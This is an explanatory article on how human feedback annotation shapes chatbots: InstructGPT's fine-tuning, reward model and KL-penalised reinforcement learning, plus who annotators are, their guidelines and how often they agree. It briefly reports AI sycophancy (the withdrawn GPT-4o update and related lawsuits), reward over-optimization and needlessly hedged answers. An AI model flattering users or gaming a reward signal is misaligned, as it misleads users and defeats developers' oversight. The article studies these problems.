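# Human feedback annotation for chatbots: its cost, its labour conditions and its effect on how models talk

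## How people teach a chatbot to answer

Human feedback annotation is paid work in which people write answers for a chatbot to imitate, or judge answers it has already produced. AI companies use the results as training data fairly late in a chatbot's development. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model processes a huge body of text, mostly from the web, while a training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and this is when companies use the annotators' work. Annotators' judgements considerably affect how a chatbot talks, including how long its answers are, how confident they sound and how flattering they are.

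A pretrained model makes a poor conversational partner because it only continues text. *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the company's GPT-3 model may well respond with similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a good continuation by the standard of pretraining, because a page that contains one such request could easily be a worksheet or a list of essay topics. Pretraining doesn't teach the model to distinguish questions on a page like that from questions somebody wants answered.

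Before post-training, a model often already has the knowledge needed for an answer. GPT-3 does much better when the user puts a few worked examples before the request, because they make an answer the likely continuation. At a minimum, post-training has to make the model answer by default, without such examples.

The method that became the template for teaching a chatbot to answer dates from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. The team took a procedure from earlier work on summarising text and applied it to the wide range of requests OpenAI's customers made. OpenAI later said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods and a slightly different way of collecting data. InstructGPT is long obsolete, but its procedure is still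 the clearest example of how annotators' work changes a model.

The procedure has three steps, each with its own set of prompts.

| Step | Training prompts | Written by annotators | Sent in by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

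### Demonstrations

In the first step, annotators from a group of about 40 contractors read prompts and wrote the answers the model should give, called demonstrations. At first they also had to write the prompts, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. OpenAI trained a first model on this material, let customers try it, and collected the prompts they typed.

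Supervised fine-tuning then repeats the pretraining calculation on the demonstrations. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the training program lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token in view of everything before it. Lowering the loss means making the annotator's wording more probable. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the main change from pretraining, apart from the text itself, is that the prompt's own tokens don't count towards the loss, so the model practises answering and not asking. Current chatbots also wrap each message in special markers that show whose turn it is. After enough examples the model reliably writes an answer when it meets the marker for its own turn, and then stops.

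The dataset had roughly 13,000 training items but was effectively smaller. Many of the annotators' prompts were templates with several worked examples attached, and the researchers made multiple items from a single template by shuffling the examples. The demonstrations were also too short to explain why later chatbots were long-winded. They averaged 38 tokens on annotators' own prompts and 88, or a few sentences, on customers' prompts.

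Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on the full set of demonstrations 16 times. It was already overfitting after the first pass by the usual test, which is how well the model predicts demonstrations kept out of training. But people's ratings of its answers kept improving. Predicting what an annotator would write is evidently a different goal from producing answers an annotator would like, and the second step trains the model directly to produce answers annotators like.

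### Comparisons and the reward model

For each prompt in the second set, the researchers had their models (mostly the fine-tuned ones from step one) write between four and nine answers, and an annotator ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ answers contains a comparison for every pair, or $K(K-1)/2$ in total, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The annotator's reading grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the number of pairs grows roughly with its square, so ranking yields more comparisons for the same amount of reading than judging each pair separately. The 33,207 prompts gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less the ties, which the researchers discarded.

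These pairs are not independent, though. If an annotator carelessly ranks the worst of nine answers first, eight comparisons are wrong. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts, the model overfit in a single pass. They got better results by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

The comparisons train a reward model, whose job is to give any answer a score that predicts what annotators would prefer. OpenAI built its reward model from a language model with 6 billion parameters, replacing the last layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other. The model's predicted probability that $y_w$ wins is

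$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which each competitor has a hidden strength and the stronger one is more likely to win.

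Suppose the reward model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick the first answer 69% of the time. If the annotator does pick it, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the annotator picks the second answer, the loss is 1.17 and the correction to the scores is a bit more than twice as strong. Training therefore adjusts the scores most on pairs that the reward model gets wrong. When the scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

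Only the gap enters the formula. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give exactly the same prediction, so a score means nothing by itself. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all scores until the annotators' demonstrations averaged 0.)

To test the reward models, the researchers split the annotators into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. These models picked the preferred answer in 72.4% of pairs from annotators whose choices they had trained on, and in 69.6% of pairs from the group left out. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models' scores are therefore informative but noisy, which is about what one should expect when the annotators agreed with each other only around 73% of the time.

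### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The third set of prompts had no human labels. The fine-tuned model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. OpenAI's run used 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, roughly eight per prompt, and no annotator read any of the answers.

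Annotators' rankings have a large influence because the reward model applies what it learns from them many times. People ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model then used a rule learned from those rankings to score answers about 250,000 times. If the rule slightly favours longer answers, for example, that bias affects every score.

The objective, leaving out one extra term, is

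$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

The goal is to adjust the chatbot $\pi$ so that its answers $y$ to the prompts $x$ in the set $D$ earn the highest average score, after a deduction that grows as those answers become more probable than they were under the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ from step one. The deduction is called the KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the chatbot's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

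Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. Even this small value can produce a substantial penalty, because the logarithm adds up over every token in an answer. If training has made each token in a 100-token answer 1.25 times as probable as before, the logarithm is about 22 and the penalty about 0.45. That would offset more than half of the gap between the two answers in the worked pair above.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgements. It was trained on comparisons between answers that mostly came from the fine-tuned model, and its scores become less trustworthy the more a text differs from those answers. An algorithm that searches only for high scores will eventually find answers that score well but that no annotator would like, a problem researchers call over-optimization. A larger $\beta$ keeps the chatbot closer to its starting point,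 where the scores are more reliable but there is less to gain.

The new model did worse than GPT-3 on several public language tests, a loss that OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls an "alignment tax". The omitted term mixes ordinary pretraining text back into the training, which reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. This worked better than a larger $\beta$, which greatly lowered the reward and never fully restored the results on two reading tests.

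Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the GPT-3 with 175 billion. For example, when asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT began writing the story.

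Most of the judges behind the 85% figure came from the group whose preferences InstructGPT had been trained on, so the figure is not a general measure of quality. A separate group that had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, which shows that the model had not merely learned to please the particular people who trained it. But these judges were also contractors from the same suppliers.

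### What each kind of data can teach

Annotators write demonstrations, which are example answers whose style the model learns to copy. Supervised fine-tuning treats every token of a demonstration as correct, so a clumsy phrase gets the same weight as the good sentence next to it. Demonstrations also don't show the model what to avoid. If the model learns only by imitation, its writing can be, at best, roughly as good as the annotators' own.

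Comparing answers shows which way to adjust the chatbot. Lambert stresses two differences from demonstrations. The annotator judges a whole answer rather than one token after another, and marks a worse answer as well as a better one. A third difference, at least as important in practice, is that the annotator only has to recognise the better answer, not write it. Repeated adjustment towards the answers annotators prefer can therefore lead the chatbot to write things that none of them could have written.

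Annotators can only rank the answers they are given, so if all nine share a mistake, the ranking will not reveal it. This is also why demonstrations come first. Annotators ranking the raw output of GPT-3 would often be choosing between lists of further requests instead of answers.

Researchers disagree about how much this training changes a model. OpenAI suggested in 2022 that the procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data that pretraining did. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* went further and proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, while alignment mostly teaches it which format to use with users, so a small set of examples could be enough. Lambert thinks this is the wrong lesson. A few thousand examples do change a model's manner and raise its scores on chat tests, but those gains don't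 always carry over to harder tasks, and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has since improved reasoning by far more than a change of format could explain. "Unlocking" seems a fair description of training on the scale of InstructGPT, and even Lambert expects a version of it to hold for light post-training. It fits much less well where a developer spends heavily on reinforcement learning.

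### Which steps remain in 2026

The three-step procedure is still used in outline, but other stages have been added around it and far fewer people write the answers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides current post-training into three parts: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches form; preference tuning, which teaches taste; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for example by running a test on code or matching a known solution. The last method needs no reward model and no annotator's opinion, but it only works where an answer can be checked, so it cannot judge whether an explanation of the moon landing suits a six-year-old.

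Supervised fine-tuning is still the first step nearly everywhere, but language models now often write the demonstrations instead of people. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million examples, compared with InstructGPT's 13,000. Other language models wrote most of Tülu 3's examples. According to Lambert, large machine-written datasets now work best for most tasks. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) also notes that recent variants of fine-tuning often use text written by models instead of people.

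Developers still train chatbots on comparisons, though not always through a reward model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot's parameters directly on the comparisons. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million preference pairs before a short run with verifiable rewards. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, most of the reinforcement learning used problems with checkable answers, and preference reward models were added at the end to refine the model for general use.

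In some recipes from 2026, developers train a set of specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each drew on more than ten. The makers of these models published accounts of their training. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have given a general picture of many repeated rounds but not full details, so it is hard to know from outside how much new human preference data goes into the most widely used chatbots.

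Developers can run the reinforcement learning step without buying human annotations. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe from September, keeps a stage that it labels RLHF, but takes its scores from a reward model that anyone can download. It takes its prompts from an existing public collection of human comparisons, but does not train on the annotators' choices in it.

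## Who does the teaching and who writes the instructions

Four groups of people teach chatbots how to answer: general contractors, experts qualified in a subject, the developer's own engineers and researchers, and ordinary users. In the projects that developers have described in detail, contractors do most of the writing and comparing. The developer's staff do much less of it, but they usually write the guidelines that annotators use to decide what counts as a good answer, so their taste influences the model through the annotators' work.

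### General contractors

General contractors need no specialist knowledge and judge replies on any subject. Nieman Lab describes a freelancer named Partika, who works in 30-minute blocks for Outlier, a platform owned by the data vendor Scale AI. She reads real, anonymised chats with products such as Meta AI or ChatGPT and rates the replies against a rubric (a written list of criteria). If a user asked for a cover letter, she checks that it covers the experience in the job description, is grammatical and has the right tone. Smith (2025) reported that Meta hires people through Outlier and a similar platform, Alignerr, to review chats.

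InstructGPT is still one of the best-documented examples of how a developer picks such people. OpenAI found candidates on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and through Scale AI, and gave them a screening test with four parts:

- Candidates marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to stir strong negative feelings. The researchers had marked the same texts and measured how often the candidate agreed with them.
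- Candidates ranked several answers to a customer's prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these from 1 to 7.
- Candidates said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third, but these were soft thresholds and the final choice was subjective. OpenAI wanted a team that could spot offence against many different groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so the fourth part asked people what offence they thought they could recognise.

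The test favoured people who already judged much as the researchers did. OpenAI then put new annotators through onboarding, gave them detailed instructions for each task and let them ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues say they kept the team small partly to make this close contact possible.

Only 19 of the roughly 40 annotators answered a voluntary survey, so it is less clear who they were. The nationality percentages work out to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The paper describes the group as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but by nationality this is true only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia.

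An earlier OpenAI project depended on an even smaller core of people. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. Ten annotators from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the data, and 46 from Surge AI, another data vendor, supplied the rest. The five most productive of these 56 people supplied about half of the total. The project collected roughly 6,200 demonstrations, at about 15 minutes each, and 21,500 comparisons, at about 10 minutes each, which is around 5,100 hours of work. Half of that is over 500 hours for each of the five, or three months of full-time work. If one of them preferred answers that open with a definition, that preference could affect about a tenth of the data.

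For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had annotators, whom it called "AI trainers", write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The trainers could consult a model's suggestions while writing the assistant's replies, so some of the wording that ChatGPT learned to imitate may have come from a model. For the comparisons, the trainers chatted with the bot. OpenAI then picked one of the bot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them.

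Unlike isolated prompts, conversations give a model practice with follow-up questions. But people who write both sides of a conversation already know what the question means, so they have little reason to write a reply asking for clarification. OpenAI noted at the launch that ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous query meant instead of asking. The way the trainers worked may partly explain this, although OpenAI didn't make that connection.

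### Subject experts

Partika's chats are often about literature, mathematics or health, where a generalist may not be able to tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's annotators to skip such prompts if they lacked the expertise. This kept bad guesses out of the data, but the model got less feedback on the questions where users most need a reliable answer.

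Developers can instead hire people who know more. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* (2023) reported that companies like OpenAI were refining their chatbots with examples from well-educated workers. WebGPT's annotators usually had at least an undergraduate degree, because the work was difficult. They were not specialists in the questions they judged, but the researchers designed the task so that they didn't have to be. Annotators decided whether a claim was *supported*, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge, rather than whether it was true.

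Judging a claim by its source is much easier than judging the claim itself, but it also changes what the model learns. Annotators may approve false claims that have respectable-looking sources and reject true claims that have none. A qualified expert can judge the claim itself, so developers now pay some experts to write demonstrations and comparisons in their own fields, and others to write rubrics for automated grading.

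### Engineers and researchers

A developer's own staff sometimes write the demonstrations. In 2023 the software company Databricks asked its employees for training examples, and more than 5,000 of them wrote about 15,000 prompts and answers, which the company released as the Dolly dataset. LIMA, a 2023 paper that argued for small training sets, used 1,000 examples. About three quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves.

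Staff also do calibration tasks, in which they judge a sample themselves and compare the annotators' judgements with their own. Nakano and colleagues completed about 100 comparisons, gave the same ones to every annotator and tracked how often the annotators agreed with them. This takes little work but has a large effect, because the researchers' answers become the standard for everyone else's.

The third job is drafting the guidelines. The InstructGPT researchers amended theirs throughout the project, whenever instructions proved confusing or inconsistent and as their own idea of what they wanted to measure became clearer. For example, they first asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful". This required too much speculation about how somebody might use the answer, so they replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the text denigrates a protected class.

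### Ordinary users

Users teach a chatbot mainly by supplying prompts and rating replies. The prompts determine what the model is trained on. OpenAI took no more than 200 prompts from any one InstructGPT customer so that heavy users would not dominate. But for most of the project, customers came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this skewed the group towards the company's own networks.

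Users usually rate an answer by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They know what they wanted, while a hired annotator has to guess, but they follow no guidelines and may click for any reason. In April 2025 OpenAI added these clicks to the reward signal for GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The resulting update was so flattering that the company withdrew it after four days, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI's published rules explicitly discouraged sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A company can instruct paid annotators to apply such a rule, but it can't stop users from clicking on the answer they enjoyed.

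### How a line in the guidelines becomes a trait

InstructGPT is the clearest example of a guideline's effect. OpenAI told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting the limits of what one knows. An annotator who follows this instruction will tend to rank a cautious answer above a blunt one. The reward model then scores phrases like "it depends" higher, even where caution is out of place, and the chatbot uses them more often.

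When the researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. It listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unpredictable factors before mentioning the possibility of "completely obliterating" the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the humility instruction partly caused this answer. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second model without the instruction.

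A line in the guidelines can also have no effect if annotators get too few chances to apply it. The published instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation say that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise and not say "It's not totally clear". Yet when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered that there was no clear answer and offered several theories. The researchers attribute this to how few training prompts contained a false premise.

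### Helpfulness first in training, last in the evaluation

OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when they worked on the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. Evaluators could still favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application.

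Suppose a user asks for an insulting joke about some nationality, and one answer supplies it while the other declines. The annotator should favour the joke under the training rule, but should normally favour the refusal under the evaluation rule.

The researchers wrote that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They didn't put these qualities first in training because the model would then have to refuse some requests, and they had not worked out which. They also worried that it might refuse innocent requests, and that different products would need different limits.

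InstructGPT's behaviour fits the training rule well. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when the researchers asked for respectful text, about equally toxic when they gave no such instruction, and much more toxic when they asked for toxic text. InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues suggest may be its greatest limitation. A model that had learned to avoid harm would have been less toxic than GPT-3 in all three conditions.

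Evaluators still strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 despite the change of rule. One likely reason is that the two rules seldom conflicted over harm, since only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content. For an ordinary request, such as rewriting a paragraph, the same answer would usually rank highest under either rule.

### Guidelines since InstructGPT

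In February 2023, after complaints that ChatGPT was politically biased, OpenAI published part of its guidelines for annotators. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives examples of a specific instruction, "do not complete requests for illegal content", and a broad one, "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". Staff also met weekly with annotators to answer questions and clarify the guidelines, so annotators learned more than the published text contains.

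Some of these guidelines prescribed how the chatbot should talk. Fortune (2023) quotes a section on "culture war" topics in which OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to argue for using more fossil fuels. If a user asked for an argument for genocide or terrorist attacks, however, ChatGPT was not to argue "from its own voice" but to describe the arguments of historical people and movements. An annotator applying this rule has to consider who appears to be speaking in an answer as well as what it contains.

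In May 2024, OpenAI published the *Model Spec*, a document about how its models should behave. OpenAI meant it as guidelines for the researchers and annotators who create RLHF data, and based it partly on documents it had already used for that purpose. OpenAI's announcement listed defaults including "Express uncertainty", which is similar to the earlier humility instruction, and ["Be thorough but efficient"](#).

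OpenAI was also working on ways for models to learn directly from the document, without annotators. A later version, *Model Spec* (2025), is in the public domain, so any developer can copy it.

Much of what outsiders know about other companies' guidelines comes from leaks. Willison's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* quotes a Reuters report on a Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for staff and contractors. Scale AI kept clients' manuals in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Google's manuals listed weaknesses of its Bard chatbot, such as trouble with complex questions, and told contractors how to address them. Meta's manuals included standards for how expressive a chatbot's speech should be.

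Data vendors also write guidelines. Futurism describes a leaked set from Surge AI, last updated in July 2024, for contractors who train models such as Anthropic's Claude. The guidelines cover topics including medical advice, hate speech and violence. Vendors that users have never heard of may therefore influence how chatbots talk.

In the most recent detailed account, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read prompts, and sometimes whole conversations, from real ChatGPT users. The annotators summarise what each user seems to want, then rate and critique a set of replies. One guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show annotators training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human-like.

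Project Lily's annotators sometimes see a summary of what the user has used ChatGPT for before, and where they may live, whereas InstructGPT's annotators had only the prompt. This extra information should help an annotator judge how much warmth is appropriate for that user, but it also exposes private details. OpenAI removes usernames and filters out personal information, but acknowledges that some gets through.

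### Whose judgement is it?

Two annotators can read the words "appropriately warm" and disagree about the same reply. How the developer should handle the disagreement depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. As an *extension* of the designers, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. As *evidence*, they provide information about a fact or about what a community thinks. As an *authority*, they have a right to decide because they represent the public.

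Suppose a user writes that she has passed her driving test and asks what insurance she needs. Answer A opens with excited congratulations, and answer B goes straight to the insurance. Three annotators prefer A and two prefer B, but the company's designers would have picked B.

| Role | Suitable annotators | Question to ask | Meaning of the 3–2 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Three annotators got it wrong, and the designers can overrule them |
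| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good judges of the community's views | Which answer would most people find appropriate? | Opinion is divided, and the training data should record the split |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | How should the chatbot talk? | A wins if majority rule applies, even though the designers prefer B |

The table omits evidence about a plain fact because Coyne thinks there is no fact about whether an excited tone is better than a neutral one. Coyne favours extension for this dispute, because the company has a legitimate interest in how its own product talks and nobody else has much of a claim to decide. Extension could perhaps be mixed with evidence, since annotators may know more than the designers about what customers like.

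That is convincing for a choice of house style, but less so when warmth affects a user's wellbeing. Cox mentions lawsuits that allege the overly sycophantic GPT-4o contributed to several suicides. Whether a certain tone harms people in distress is a question of fact, and designers can be wrong about it. Coyne also treats the cultural appropriateness of a tone as a matter of community standards, for which annotators supply evidence. Tone therefore raises several questions, which a single rating for warmth combines. In general, Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities and choosing the annotators, instructions and pooling method for each.

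InstructGPT comes closest to extension. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened candidate annotators for agreement with their own views. Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work as evidence, because the company let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. But Anthropic also discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel, which mixed the researchers' views into the evidence. Authority is rarer, and Coyne's examples include "jury learning", a 2022 proposal in which a developer specifies which groups of annotators should decide, and in what proportions.

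Coyne also argues that instructions to judge what is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leave annotators unsure whose standard to apply, and that this may partly explain why they disagree so often. InstructGPT's survey doesn't settle the matter. All 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made their task clear, which seems to contradict Coyne, but two people can both find the word "helpful" clear and mean different things by it.

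In practice, a developer may never see a 3–2 vote. To save money, OpenAI had only one annotator judge most of InstructGPT's comparisons. If that person liked the congratulations, answer A was recorded as the winner, with no sign that others would have disagreed. The reward model then learned whichever taste was more common across thousands of such choices. This was something like a majority vote, though nobody had decided to settle disagreements that way.

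Coyne's sharpest criticism is of how companies describe this process in public. If a developer chooses people for their agreement, tells them what to prefer, and then presents the chatbot's manner as what people preferred, it appears to hand them responsibility for that manner while remaining responsible itself.

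## What an annotator's choice records

Coyne's three roles concern what an annotator's choice ought to stand for. What it actually stands for depends on why the annotator clicked, and the training data leaves the reason out. A click on answer A could record any of four things:

- A *settled preference* is a liking that the annotator already had and will still have next week.
- A *judgement of quality* is a belief that A serves the user better, for instance because it is correct, whether or not the annotator enjoys reading it.
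- A *reading of the guidelines* is a belief that the developer's rules favour A.
- A *guess* is a click with none of these behind it.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A cheerfully recommends a hot wash in two sentences. Answer B is a long paragraph that recommends cold water and warns that hot water shrinks wool. The guidelines limit answers to fewer than 50 words. One annotator likes short, cheerful answers and picks A. A second prefers B but picks A because B breaks the word limit. A third knows nothing about washing wool and picks A because it is on the left. A fourth knows that A would ruin the jumper and picks B. The dataset contains three votes for A and one for B, and the reward model treats all three votes for A as the same kind of evidence.

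The first of these annotators would probably pick A again whatever changed. The second would switch if the developer dropped the word limit, the third if the answers swapped sides, and the fourth on learning that this particular wool survives a hot wash. A developer could find all this out by repeating comparisons, rewording the instructions and swapping the order of the answers, but this costs money, and an ordinary comparison records only one click under one set of conditions. Developers mostly rely on a cruder measure, the agreement rate, which is how often two people make the same choice.

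### What agreement rates show

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues measured 73% agreement between annotators and 74% between annotators and researchers, counting half an agreement when one person chose a tie and the other chose a winner.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found much lower agreement rates in an early OpenAI project. They trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to continue stories in a cheerful way and to summarise Reddit posts, and annotators from Scale AI picked the best of four texts. Two people who choose at random agree 50% of the time with two options, but 25% with four. The last column of the table adjusts for this by dividing the agreement above chance by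 the maximum possible agreement above chance. For InstructGPT's training annotators, that is (72.6 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 45%.

| Task | Who made the choices | Agreement | Chance | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Two training annotators | 72.6% | 50% | 45% |
| InstructGPT | Two held-out annotators | 77.3% | 50% | 55% |
| WebGPT | Two annotators | 73% | about 50% | about 46% |
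| Cheerful stories, 2019 | Two annotators | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| Cheerful stories, 2019 | Two researchers | 62% | 25% | 49% |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two annotators | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 48% |

The number of options therefore explains only part of the low agreement rates from 2019. Corrected for chance, the rate for the researchers, who had designed the tasks, was about the same as for InstructGPT's annotators, while the rate for the hired annotators was far lower. Even the researchers chose different summaries as the best almost 40% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues point out that each of the four summaries usually had some flaw, so choosing the best meant deciding which flaw mattered least, and honest people disagree about that.

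Oddly, the held-out InstructGPT annotators, who had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed with each other more often than those who had. Perhaps they happened to get easier comparisons. If not, selecting people for agreement with the researchers did little to make them agree with each other.

A single agreement rate is also compatible with very different explanations. Here are three that would each produce about 73%:

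- Every pair has a better answer, and each annotator finds it 84% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, and 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73.
- The better answer is obvious in 45% of pairs, and everyone guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses match, which gives 0.45 + 0.55/2, or about 0.73 again.
- Nobody errs or guesses, but tastes differ. On every pair 84% of people firmly prefer one answer and 16% firmly prefer the other.

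The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If annotators make random mistakes, a developer can hire several per pair of answers and take the majority's choice. If they are guessing between equally good answers, extra votes waste money, though the guesses do little harm. If tastes differ, a majority vote erases a real minority preference. Asking the same people twice would separate differences in taste from the other two causes, because people with firm tastes would repeat their choices.

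High agreement wouldn't prove that the labels are right, either. Annotators who all pick the longer answer without reading it agree perfectly.

### The argument that many labels are not preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers have put great effort into combining people's preferences and very little into checking that they have collected any. The argument runs roughly as follows:

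1. RLHF assumes that an annotator has a preference about the answers and that the task captures it.
2. People readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a classic study from 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues many people's answers to the same question, months apart, were close to random.
3. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They choose differently when they hear of a "90% survival rate" than when they hear of a "10% mortality rate".
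4. People understand the same criterion differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another.
5. These problems are most serious for unfamiliar questions about values, and developers ask annotators many such questions, for example about harm or political neutrality.
6. Someone with a genuine preference should respond similarly to equivalent questions, and annotators often don't.
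7. Some labels therefore carry little or no information about what people want, and developers should find out which ones before combining them.

Premises 2 to 4 rest on decades of research outside AI. Ghafouri and colleagues sensibly exempt from their claim choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, which they expect usually reflect stable preferences. Most of the dispute is about premise 6, which they test on two public datasets.

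The first is PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases where someone gave an identical answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, meaning the annotator had no opinion to measure. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, including one where a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54. An annotator could reasonably see that answer as balanced on one day and evasive on another.

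The researchers picked these 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases can't show how common inconsistency is. They also estimate that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs with similar prompts. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because similar prompts can receive answers of different quality. In a stricter analysis, they found 136 conflicting pairs, and only 65 of those contained the same answer twice.

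The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The prompts include three pairs, each of which makes the same request in two different wordings. Annotators rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

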